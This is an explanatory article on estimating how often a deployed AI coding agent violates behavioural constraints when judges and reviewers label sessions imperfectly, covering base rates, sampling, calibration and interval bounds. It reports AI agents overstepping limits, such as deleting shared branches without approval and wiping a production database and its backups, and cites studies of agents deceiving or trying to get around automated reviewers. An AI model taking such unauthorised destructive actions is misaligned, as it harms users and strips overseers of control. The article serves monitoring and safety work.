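# Monitoring how often an AI system breaks its behavioural constraints when the labels are noisy

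## Why count violations instead of giving one verdict

A behavioural constraint is a rule about what an AI system may do, worded so that a reviewer can judge from a piece of the system's work whether the system broke it. "Never read out a customer's home address" is a behavioural constraint, but "Be considerate" is not one until somebody writes down what would count as a breach. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, uses the term for safety constraints, norms, rules and regulations, including rules that extend over time. A duty to ask before acting is one such rule, because a reviewer has to check both what happened and in what order.

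The familiar way to check a constraint is a test that the system passes or fails. In monitoring, the operator instead watches the system in use, has each session marked as a violation or not, and estimates the violation rate, the true share of sessions in which the system breaks the constraint.

A coding agent, a language model that writes software and runs commands with little supervision, might be under the constraint that it must not take destructive actions without authorisation. Real agents do break this constraint. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about its coding agent, describes cases adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

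### What one pass or one failure can tell

A language model samples each word, or fragment of a word, from a probability distribution, so the same instruction can lead it to run different commands each time. A test session therefore shows only one of many possible outcomes. Suppose the agent breaks its constraint in one of every 200 sessions on average. A single test session will be clean 99.5% of the time. A tester who runs 100 sessions still has a 61% chance of seeing no violations, and needs 598 sessions to bring that chance below 5%. An operator running 10,000 sessions a week would have about 50 violations in that time.

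Developers can reduce randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but setting it to zero does not make an agent behave the same way every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that an agent's single-run benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, so a single run could not have shown which tasks it passed consistently.

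Safety failures also occur at temperature zero. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent each prompt to a model 100 times and found failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. These averages combine prompts that fail every time with prompts that fail occasionally, and they come from safety-test prompts, so they should not be applied to a coding agent. Broadwater's framing is still useful for any system in use: almost any failure can occur, so what matters is how often it occurs under realistic conditions.

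More testing helps, but a clean record still leaves a range of possible rates. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to avoid a particular security mistake and found that 2,000 attempts typically showed no failure. Even with perfect labels, 2,000 clean sessions only rule out violation rates above roughly 0.15% at 95% confidence. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to measure the rates before and after training, because the number of attempts needed for a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the rate.

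Reichherzer and colleagues also point to published safety reports that give figures of this sort. In its o1 report, OpenAI said that 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts were flagged as deceptive. In its GPT-6 Astra report, it gave a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. Readers can work out how uncertain the o1 figure is because the report includes the number of prompts. A percentage alone is much less useful. Four violations in 10,000 sessions would also round to 0.0%, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not establish that nothing happened.

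A single failure misleads in the opposite direction. In 2026 a coding agent at the company PocketOS, reportedly working on a task in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system), deleted the production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to motivate a benchmark. The incident shows that an agent can do this, and for damage on that scale one case may be reason enough to act. But we can't tell from it whether agents do this in one session out of a hundred or one out of a million.

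The benchmark provides a denominator, but not one drawn from ordinary use. Ji and colleagues wrote 69 kinds of operations task, each in 32 versions that vary in how much they specify about the action, its target and its consequences. They then ran coding agents on all 2,208 prompts with the usual requests for confirmation switched off. The agents acted on the wrong target or beyond the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted (the abstract gives the same range for all runs). This is a serious finding about vague instructions, but an operator whose users mostly write clear ones would expect a far lower rate, and can learn the actual rate only by sampling those users' sessions.

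### From a verdict to a rate

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue for this change in general terms in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. They want auditors to treat their work as a statistical problem, "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty", and to continue it for as long as the system is in use. Their argument is based on what tests before release miss. A benchmark examines a model more or less alone, while the deployed system also includes data pipelines, other software and people. Users change their behaviour in response to the system and find uses for it that nobody tested. Companies under pressure to release quickly have reason to optimise for the benchmark, and sometimes they cheat, as in the paper's example of Volkswagen's diesel scandal.

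The argument about coverage is older than language-model agents. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into live operation, needed because no test suite can cover every situation a system will meet.

Vadlamani and colleagues view an audit as a way to estimate the risk that a system violates a constraint, report how uncertain the estimate is, and trigger an intervention when the risk passes an acceptable threshold. In their position paper, they do not say what threshold to choose or how many sessions to examine, and they name the lack of trusted specifications, especially for safety, as one of the main obstacles.

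*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains why the image-sharing platform Pinterest does not rely on user reports to measure violations. Users under-report many harms, some do not report content they went looking for, and rare categories bring in too few reports to show a trend. Pinterest instead draws a random sample every day and estimates the share of views that went to violating content. Across its policies, that share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Counting complaints about a coding agent probably has the same problem, since a user who has not noticed that the agent deleted a branch will not complain about it.

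Suppose the coding agent's operator tolerates violations in 0.5% of sessions and wants to be sure of catching a rise to 1%. Both numbers are invented, but noisy labels start to cause problems at rates of about this size.

### What labelling mistakes do to the count

Someone or something has to decide whether each session contains a violation. When there are thousands of sessions a day, people can read only a few, so a judge (a language model that labels another system's work) usually handles the rest. Both people and judges make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session that included one planted, plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was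 studying its own product, and people clicking through prompts mid-task are not careful reviewers reading a finished transcript, but both the testers and the classifier missed a substantial share of the dangerous commands.

Two numbers describe a labeller's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that it flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of compliant sessions that it wrongly flags. Let the operator use a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, and call it Judge A. If the true violation rate is 1%, then 10,000 sessions should divide, on average, like this:

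| | Constraint broken | Constraint kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags the session | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Judge A does not flag it | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The TPR comes from the left-hand column (90 of 100) and the FPR from the middle one (198 of 9,900). The flag rate, which is all the operator sees without further checks, comes from the top row: 288 of 10,000, or 2.88%. In general, for a violation rate *v*,

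flag rate = TPR × *v* + FPR × (1 − *v*),

which here is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288. Only 90 of the 288 flags, about 31%, are real violations.

Judge A correctly classifies about 98% of compliant sessions and 90% of violating ones, but more than two thirds of its flags are still wrong. There are 99 compliant sessions for every violating one, so even a 2% error rate on compliant sessions produces more false flags than correct ones. For the same reason, it is more useful to reduce the FPR first. If Judge A caught every violation, the share of correct flags would rise only to 34%. Halving its FPR to 0.01 without changing the TPR would raise that share to 48%.

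Psychologists call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the term to monitors of AI behaviour. *StepShield* (2026) reports a judge that catches 95.4% of rogue agent runs with an FPR of 5.6%. On a test set where 8.1% of runs are rogue, about 60% of its alerts are correct. If the same judge monitored the coding agent, with violations at 1%, only about 15% would be correct. Dobi and colleagues work through an example with a violation rate of 0.1%, closer to the rates at Pinterest. At that rate, an FPR of just 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags false, and with a TPR of 0.90 the measured rate is about 90% too high.

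The false positive rate also depends on which compliant sessions the labeller meets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detector with a respectable score of 0.879 on the usual measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless runs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When 2% of runs were attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, so only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. That share was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard cases.

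Anthropic's engineering post reports that an early version of its classifier had an FPR of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls (single commands or similar actions by the agent) and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. That FPR is a fifth of Judge A's, but it is measured per call, while Judge A labels whole sessions. If each session contained 50 calls and errors were independent, the classifier would wrongly block at least one call in about 18% of harmless sessions.

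The choice of ratio from the table also matters. The same 198 wrong flags are 2% of compliant sessions but 69% of all flags. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a public dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal justice agencies used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false-positive rates and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, defended it by citing the share of positive predictions that turned out wrong. Both sides used the same data, but nobody had agreed beforehand which measure to judge the tool by.

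A monitor that tracks the violation rate can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm when the true rate is within the tolerated rate, or it can fail to raise an alarm when the true rate has climbed to 1%. False alarms are different from Judge A's false positives, which occur every day and do no harm to a monitor that allows for them.

An operator who compares the flag rate directly with the tolerated 0.5% makes no allowance for the judge's errors. Judge A flags 2% of sessions even when the agent never breaks the constraint, so the alarm would never stop. Anyone who knows the TPR and FPR can calculate the violation rate from the flag rate, but the flag rate changes little when the violation rate does. At the tolerated rate, 10,000 sessions produce 45 correct flags and 199 wrong ones, for a total of 244. Doubling the violation rate to 1% raises the total to 288, an increase of only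 18%. The count would also reach 288 if violations stayed at 0.5% and Judge A's FPR rose from 2% to 2.44%, for example because users had started to bring unfamiliar kinds of work.

Random variation makes the difference even harder to detect. In 1,000 sessions the expected numbers of flags are 24 and 29, and a count of that size typically varies by about five from one batch to the next. An operator who checks the count every day is also more likely to get a false alarm.

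## Defining a violation and setting the tolerated rate

The coding agent's operator tolerates violations in 0.5% of sessions, but the meaning of that figure depends on several definitions. The operator should settle these definitions before anyone labels a session, because each can change the reported rate by a large factor. Someone who has already seen the results will be tempted to choose the definitions that make the rate look best.

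### What to count

Suppose an agent must not delete a branch on the shared server unless the user has approved the deletion. In one week it handles 10,000 sessions of about 50 commands each, and it makes one unauthorised deletion in each of 50 sessions. It has then violated the constraint in 0.5% of sessions but about 0.01% of commands. Suppose also that 1,000 of the sessions involved a request to tidy up branches, and that all 50 violations happened in those sessions. The same behaviour then gives a violation rate of 5% among those sessions, ten times the rate across all sessions.

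The operator can use the rate over all sessions to estimate how much damage to expect from a week's traffic. The rate among clean-up sessions is a better measure of the agent's behaviour, because it doesn't move when users merely change what they ask for. If clean-up requests double and the agent is as careless as before, the rate over all sessions rises to 1%, which is the level the operator wanted to catch, while the rate among clean-up sessions stays at 5%. It is safer to define a clean-up session by what the user asked for than by what the agent did. Otherwise an agent that starts deleting branches unprompted adds sessions to the denominator as well as to the count of violations.

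Counting commands also causes a statistical problem, because the usual formulas for uncertainty assume independent units. An agent that misreads one instruction may delete twelve branches in a row, and those deletions are not independent. Separate sessions come closer to independence, so the running example counts sessions, and a session with twelve unauthorised deletions counts once. However, longer sessions give the agent more chances to break the constraint, so the rate can rise because sessions have grown longer.

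Published results differ by similar factors. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had language models refine research proposals over several turns, each under five to eight hard constraints. When the user kept pressing for improvements, Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from at least one constraint in 25.0% of runs, but from only 2.6% of the individual constraints. The choice of unit explains much of the gap, because a run with one lapse out of six constraints counts as a full violation on the first measure and as a sixth of one on the second. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two figures also come from different judge prompts.

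### Sessions that are neither kept nor broken

A labeller who can only answer "kept" or "broken" will have to guess in some sessions. Four outcomes cover the cases:

| What the log shows | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The user approves, then the agent deletes the branch | Kept |
| The agent deletes the branch without approval | Broken |
| The user never asks for clean-up and the agent deletes nothing | Not applicable |
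| The agent deletes the branch, but the log does not record approvals | Undecided |

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) show how much the detection of violations depends on the log. They wrote general rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval" and applied them to recorded agent runs. In one run, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool that confirms a deletion, and then deleted the record. The rule did not flag the deletion because the approval came first. In another run, the agent exported data with no approval anywhere in the log, and the rule flagged it.

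The rules did much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, because its recordings contain no approvals. Every risky action therefore looked unauthorised, and the rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the recordings rather than the rules' logic, and that seems right. An operator with logs like these should mark such sessions as undecided and start recording approvals. Until then, the operator can report the violation rate as a range. For example, if 50 of 10,000 sessions broke a constraint and another 30 are undecided, the rate is between 0.5% and 0.8%.

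"Not applicable" needs similar care, since a session with no deletions satisfies a rule about deletions, and a formal checker will count the rule as kept. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a framework that partly separates these cases. Each of its rules has an assumption about the environment, such as "the policy service supplies valid authorisation information", and a guarantee that the agent must meet when the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent does not attribute a violation to the agent. But if the assumption holds and nobody requests a refund, a rule about refunds still counts as met. To get the narrower denominator, the operator has to count the requests separately.

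### How a program checks a rule

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that deals with checking a running system against a formal rule. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, and updates the automaton's state after each event in the log.

The automaton for a simplified rule, "no deletion on the shared server before the user approves", needs only three states. It starts in *waiting*. An approval moves it to *approved*, a deletion moves it to *broken*, and any other command leaves it in *waiting*. Once it reaches *approved* or *broken*, it stays there.

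A rule is *approved* if every possible continuation of the session satisfies it, *broken* if every possible continuation violates it, and *waiting* otherwise. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines the verdicts true, false and undecided in the same way. When the session ends, a ContrAgent monitor turns a *waiting* verdict into a final one. For example, a duty to notify the user after a deletion stays *waiting* during the session and counts as *broken* if the session ends without the notice.

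The three-state version lets one approval cover every later deletion. A stricter rule would tie each approval to a named branch, so the monitor would have to record which branches the user had approved. Kekatos and colleagues use a logic that can express such a rule, along with time limits such as "consent within the last 24 hours".

Even a mechanical rule can contain mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues set their keyword patterns before measuring anything, then found that the approval keyword "ack" also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and that some read-only commands were counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. An operator who corrects a definition partway through the year should rescore the earlier sessions, or the correction will look like a change in the agent.

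### Why a rate needs an interval

An automaton can determine whether the agent broke the rule in one session, but not whether the agent breaks the rule in more than 0.5% of sessions, because no finite log is enough to settle that. For example, 50 violations in 10,000 sessions are compatible with an underlying rate of either 0.4% or 0.6%. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* that monitors built on finite automata can't check statistical properties.

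*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) describes monitors for fairness, for instance whether a bank lends to two groups of applicants at different rates. The monitors keep running counts instead of a fixed set of states, and after each observation they output an interval that should contain the true value. The ideas carry over easily to violation rates, since a violation rate is one probability and a fairness gap is usually the difference between two.

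"Should contain" can mean two things, which Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, define precisely. Let *v*ₜ be the true value after *t* sessions, *I*ₜ the monitor's interval at that point, and δ the accepted probability of error, say 5%. The monitor is pointwise sound if

for every *t*: P(*v*ₜ lies in *I*ₜ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and uniformly sound if

P(*v*ₜ lies in *I*ₜ for every *t*) ≥ 1 − δ.

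With pointwise soundness, an operator who looks only on one date chosen in advance has at most a 5% chance of seeing a wrong interval, but one who keeps looking will almost surely see one eventually. If the operator computes a separate 95% interval from each week's sessions, the chance that at least one of 52 intervals is wrong is about 93%. Uniform soundness limits the chance of ever seeing a wrong interval to 5%. Anytime-valid methods provide this guarantee, but their intervals are wider.

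The operator also has to say which value the interval is meant to contain. Cano and colleagues distinguish the share of past events with a given outcome, the average underlying probability over the period, and the current probability. If the agent's developer replaces the underlying model mid-month, the month's average may be a poor estimate of the current probability.

No monitor can guarantee anything about long-run behaviour without assumptions. Cano and colleagues prove this with an example that can be adapted directly to this setting. An agent that follows the constraint for its first *k* sessions and breaks it in every later session has the same log up to session *k* as an agent that never breaks it.

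Tracking the current rate also requires assumptions. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes monitors that follow a changing system, but they need a formula for how each event shifts the average, such as how far one default lowers a group's mean credit score. Nobody has such a formula for a coding agent after a model update. In practice, the operator assumes that the rate is constant within a window short enough to make that believable.

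### The tolerated rate and the rate to catch

A sensible way to choose the tolerated rate, which statistics cannot supply, is to convert it into a number of incidents. At 10,000 sessions a week, a rate of 0.5% means about 50 unauthorised deletions. If restoring a branch takes an hour, the repairs take about 50 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job. At 100,000 sessions a week, the same rate means about 500 incidents, so an operator who cares about the number of incidents should lower the tolerated rate as traffic grows.

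Even after the tolerated rate is set, there may be too few trials to tell whether the agent meets it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents, bases the verdict on a confidence interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In the report's example, the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. Recomputing the intervals gives 78.6% to 95.7% after 50 trials and 82.6% to 94.5% after 100, both inconclusive. After 200 trials the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent passes.

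The same method works for violations, with the direction reversed. The examples here assume, for now, that reviewers label every session correctly. Six violations in 2,000 sessions give an interval of 0.14% to 0.65%, which is inconclusive because it contains the tolerated rate of 0.5%. Fifteen violations in 5,000 sessions, the same observed rate, give an interval of 0.18% to 0.49%, so the agent passes because the whole interval is below the tolerated rate.

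AgentAssay does not separate the agent's failures from the labeller's. When a language model does the labelling, Bhardwaj treats the agent and the judge as one random process, so the verdict is about the flag rate. Even a flawless agent would fail a 0.5% limit given enough sessions labelled by Judge A.

If an agent's violation rate is almost exactly the tolerated rate, the test could remain inconclusive for a very long time, so the operator also needs to set a higher rate that the monitor must catch, which is 1% in the running example. AgentAssay's sequential test similarly uses a required pass rate and a second rate lower by a chosen margin. The gap between the two rates largely determines how much data the test needs. With correct labels, the operator could examine 2,480 sessions and raise the alarm at 19 violations or more. This plan gives a false alarm just under 5% of the time when the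 true rate is 0.5%, and catches a true rate of 1% about 90% of the time. To catch a true rate of 0.6% equally reliably, the operator would need about 46,000 sessions.

The plan's guarantees are weak when the true rate is between the two rates. At a true rate of 0.7%, for example, it raises the alarm about 38% of the time. An operator who finds that too low should reduce the higher rate and pay for more labels.

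### Severity, and constraints with no tolerated rate

A tolerated rate of 0.5% may be reasonable for deleting a branch that a colleague can restore in an hour, but it is far too high for deleting a production database with no backup. If one rate covers both, the common, minor violations will hide a rise in the rare, severe ones.

The measured violation rate can depend more on the cut-off between severity classes than on the agent's behaviour. In a small coding pilot, Kruthof recorded violations in 16 of 20 runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (80%) when any stretching of a constraint counted, but the rate was 0% when only the more serious breaches counted. The operator should write down the classes with examples and set a tolerated rate for each. A handful of classes is probably enough, and monitoring more of them separately raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent monitors, each with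 a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

The worst class of violations calls for a program that checks each command before it runs, rather than a count afterwards. If the agent destroys irreplaceable data in one of a week's 10,000 sessions, a random sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including that session, and the data are gone either way. ContrAgent can check commands in advance, as can *MENTOR* (2026), which blocks an unsafe call and advises the agent on a permitted one. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that its system, Agent-C, achieved 100% conformance with its rules across several benchmarks.

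That figure applies to the rules as written, which won't stop a dangerous command they don't cover. Blocking also interrupts legitimate work. The general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 79.2% of harmless banking runs, so a blocker built on them would have held up many ordinary payments. Blocking doesn't entirely remove the labelling problem either, since *MENTOR* relies on a language model to interpret tasks and tool outputs in ordinary language. Counting the blocked attempts is still worthwhile, because they show how often the agent would have done the damage without the blocker.

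### Different tasks, different rates

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated tasks, most of them several times, and recorded how often it ended in a safety violation:

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
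| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The pooled rate is 52%, which does not describe any of the four. The 100% is probably too high, because the labels depended on which tools the agent used and not on what it sent. An agent that read sensitive data and then emailed a properly cleaned summary could still count as violating. The 3% is also uncertain, since two violations in 67 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, even before accounting for the many runs that repeated the same task. But no plausible correction would bring these two rates close together.

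Differences this large make a pooled rate sensitive to the mix of work. If 90% of a service's sessions are code debugging and 10% are research and communication, the rates in the table give an overall rate of 12.7%. If the second kind of work grows to 20% of sessions, the overall rate rises to 22.4%, although the agent is no worse at either kind. An operator who tracked the two rates separately would see that both were unchanged and that the mix of sessions had shifted.

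Tolerated rates may also differ by task type, since the same lapse does more harm in some settings than in others. Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that a medical agent should face a stricter threshold than a coding assistant. Their threshold is for interrupting a single run, but the same reasoning applies to a tolerated rate.

### Drawing the sample

Reviewers cannot read 10,000 sessions a week, so they have to read a sample. In a simple random sample, every session has the same chance of selection, so the share of violations in the sample equals the true rate on average. The operator needs a complete list of sessions, including crashed and abandoned ones, and should use a random number generator to choose from it. If rates differ by task type, it makes sense to draw a separate random sample from each type. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so a sample of 1,000 is about as informative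 about ten million sessions as it is about 100,000.

Reviewing only flagged sessions is a good way to find violations, since most of them should be there, but a bad way to measure how often they occur. At a true rate of 1%, reviewers would confirm 90 of Judge A's 288 flags per 10,000 sessions. If a worse judge caught only 45% of violations, with the same FPR of 2%, and the agent violated in 2% of sessions, the judge would flag 286 sessions and reviewers would again confirm 90. The results are nearly identical even though the second agent violates twice as often, and reviewers can't tell the two cases apart without reading some unflagged sessions. From the flagged sessions alone, they can conclude only that at least 0.9% of all sessions contained a violation.

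Reviewing only the runs that a model judge fails can miss most violations. In Kruthof's study, reviewers who didn't know which model had produced each run found violations in 30 of 109 runs. The model judge failed only five of those 30, and two of the other 79. If reviewers had checked only those seven runs, they would have confirmed violations in 4.6% of all runs instead of 27.5%.

### What a clean sample rules out

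When violations are rare, a random sample may well contain none, and the operator then needs to know how high the rate could still be.

If the true violation rate is *v*, one session is clean with probability 1 − *v*, and *n* independent sessions are all clean with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *v* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *v*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *v*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When *v* is small, ln(1 − *v*) is close to −*v*, and so

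*v* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a violation rate above 0.5%, the operator needs about 3/0.005 = 600 clean sessions (the exact figure is 598). One violation in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the equation still holds. Dhodapkar and Pishori also tried a smaller model, Claude Haiku, and found a violation rate of 0% in code debugging and in system administration, from about five runs in each. Solving the equation for *n* = 5 gives an upper bound of 45%, so these results are almost uninformative. Dhodapkar and Pishori also note that the sample is too small for statistical significance.

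The rule also assumes that the operator fixed the sample size in advance and that the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 90% of violations, the bound rises to about 3.3/*n*. The rule doesn't work for Judge A's raw flags, because a sample of 600 would almost always contain some false positives. Even with perfect reviewers, showing that violations happen in fewer than one session in a million would take about three million clean sessions.

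## Measuring how reliable the labellers are

Judge A's TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.02 are invented, but a real operator has to measure both using a calibration set. Each session in this set has the judge's label and a reference label, which the operator treats as true. People usually assign the reference label by reading the whole session and checking it against the written definition of a violation, with a senior reviewer settling disagreements.

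Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, describe an audit of this kind. They had developed a way to make audio-language models, which answer spoken requests, refuse harmful ones, and they used a language model to judge whether each response was safe. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing its verdict or knowing which model had produced the response:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
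|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Annotators: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |

The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses, a TPR of 98.4%, and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, an FPR of 13.7%. Lin and colleagues give the false-negative rate as 3/500, but it should be divided by the number of unsafe responses, and 3/186 is 1.6%. The error matters little here, but if only 1% of responses were violations, dividing by all responses would give a judge that missed every violation a false-negative rate of only 1%.

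Both estimates need an interval. Wilson's formula works reasonably well even when a share is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed share *p* among *n* units, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For the TPR, *n* is the number of violations, and for the FPR it is the number of compliant units. The audit's intervals are 95.4% to 99.5% for the TPR and 10.3% to 17.9% for the FPR.

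The operator should hide the judge's labels from reviewers, as Lin and colleagues did, because a reviewer who sees a label may defer to it. The calibration set should also leave out any session used to write or tune the judge's prompt, because the judge will probably do better on those sessions than on new ones.

### Why a random sample is not enough

Lin and colleagues had 186 unsafe responses because they were testing models with harmful requests. In the coding agent's ordinary traffic, with violations in 1% of sessions, a random sample of 1,000 sessions contains about ten with violations. If Judge A flags nine of those ten, the interval for its TPR is 60% to 98%, which is too wide to be much use. The same sample contains about 990 compliant sessions, and if Judge A flags 20 of them, the interval for its FPR is 1.3% to 3.1%.

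To estimate a TPR of about 0.90 to within five percentage points, the operator needs roughly 140 violations. A random sample would need about 14,000 sessions to include that many if the agent violates its constraints in 1% of sessions, or about 28,000 if it does so at its tolerated rate of 0.5%.

Flagged sessions alone can't be used to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, just as they couldn't be used to estimate the violation rate. The judge flagged every session in such a sample, whether violating or compliant, so both rates come out at 100%. Reviewers also have to read some unflagged sessions, and the operator has to weight each reviewed session by the number of sessions it represents.

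Suppose reviewers read all 288 sessions that Judge A flagged in a week and a random tenth of the rest:

| | Sessions in the week | Sessions read | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 288 | 288 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 9,712 | 971 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With the weights, the TPR is 90/(90 + 10) = 90%. The FPR is 2%, because 198 of about 9,900 compliant sessions were flagged. An operator who forgot the weights would get a TPR of 90/91, or 99%, and an FPR of 198/1,168, or 17%.

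Berlin and Swanda (2026) used a design like this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. For each category of harm, they sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's pipeline had flagged as suspect and 1,000 that it had treated as negative, then reweighted the results to match ordinary traffic.

Reweighting removes the bias but does little for the precision of the TPR, because the uncertainty is about how many violations Judge A missed, and the flagged sessions only show how many it caught. Finding one violation among 971 unflagged sessions is compatible with about 2 to 56 missed violations in the whole week, so the interval for the TPR is still 61% to 98%.

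The operator can narrow this interval by finding the unflagged sessions that could contain a violation. The shared server keeps its own record of deleted branches, and a session with no deleted branch cannot contain an unauthorised deletion. Suppose 800 of the 9,712 unflagged sessions include a branch deletion. If reviewers read all 800, they will find all ten missed violations, and the interval for the TPR will shrink to 82.6% to 94.5%. They will have read 1,088 sessions in total, fewer than in the design above.

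Many constraints have no such precondition. For those, the operator can use a second, more easily triggered detector to pick out suspicious unflagged sessions, then read many of these and a small sample of the rest. Staged violations are also easy to produce, but testing the judge on them only measures how well it catches violations that somebody thought to stage.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studies judges that decide whether an attack has made a language model produce harmful text. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models and collected human labels for 6,642 outputs, all of which one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Labelling only flagged outputs was reasonable, because one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail. People considered 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful, or 21.6% (the paper swaps this percentage with its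 complement), so almost four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. Without labels for unflagged outputs, the study can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

### Agreement and kappa

Published evaluations often summarise a judge by how often it agrees with people. When 1% of sessions contain violations, Judge A agrees with the reference label in 97.9% of sessions, while a judge that never flags anything agrees in 99%.

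Cohen's kappa tries to fix this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from two labellers who flag at their usual rates but independently of each other, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Judge A flags 2.88% of sessions and the reference label marks 1%, so *p*ₑ = 0.0288 × 0.01 + 0.9712 × 0.99 = 0.962. With *p*ₒ = 0.979, judge A's kappa is 0.46, while the judge that never flags gets 0.

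Raw agreement can be very high while kappa is close to zero. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges the same answers in English and five other languages. They then checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On 300 answers about topics such as regulated advice, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two sets of labels, was only 0.09. Another judge's verdicts matched 100% of the time, and the published table gives no alpha for it because alpha can't be calculated when every verdict is the same. The study had no reference labels, so even a high alpha would have shown only that a judge was consistent.

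One drawback of kappa for a monitor is that it depends on how common violations are, even if the judge's behaviour doesn't change. Judge A's kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.30 when the violation rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The judge in Lin and colleagues' audit had a kappa of 0.811, which they call substantial, on a sample where 37% of responses were unsafe. With the same TPR and FPR, its kappa would be 0.11 if the violation rate were 1%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report raw agreement alongside the corrected figures partly because of this effect.

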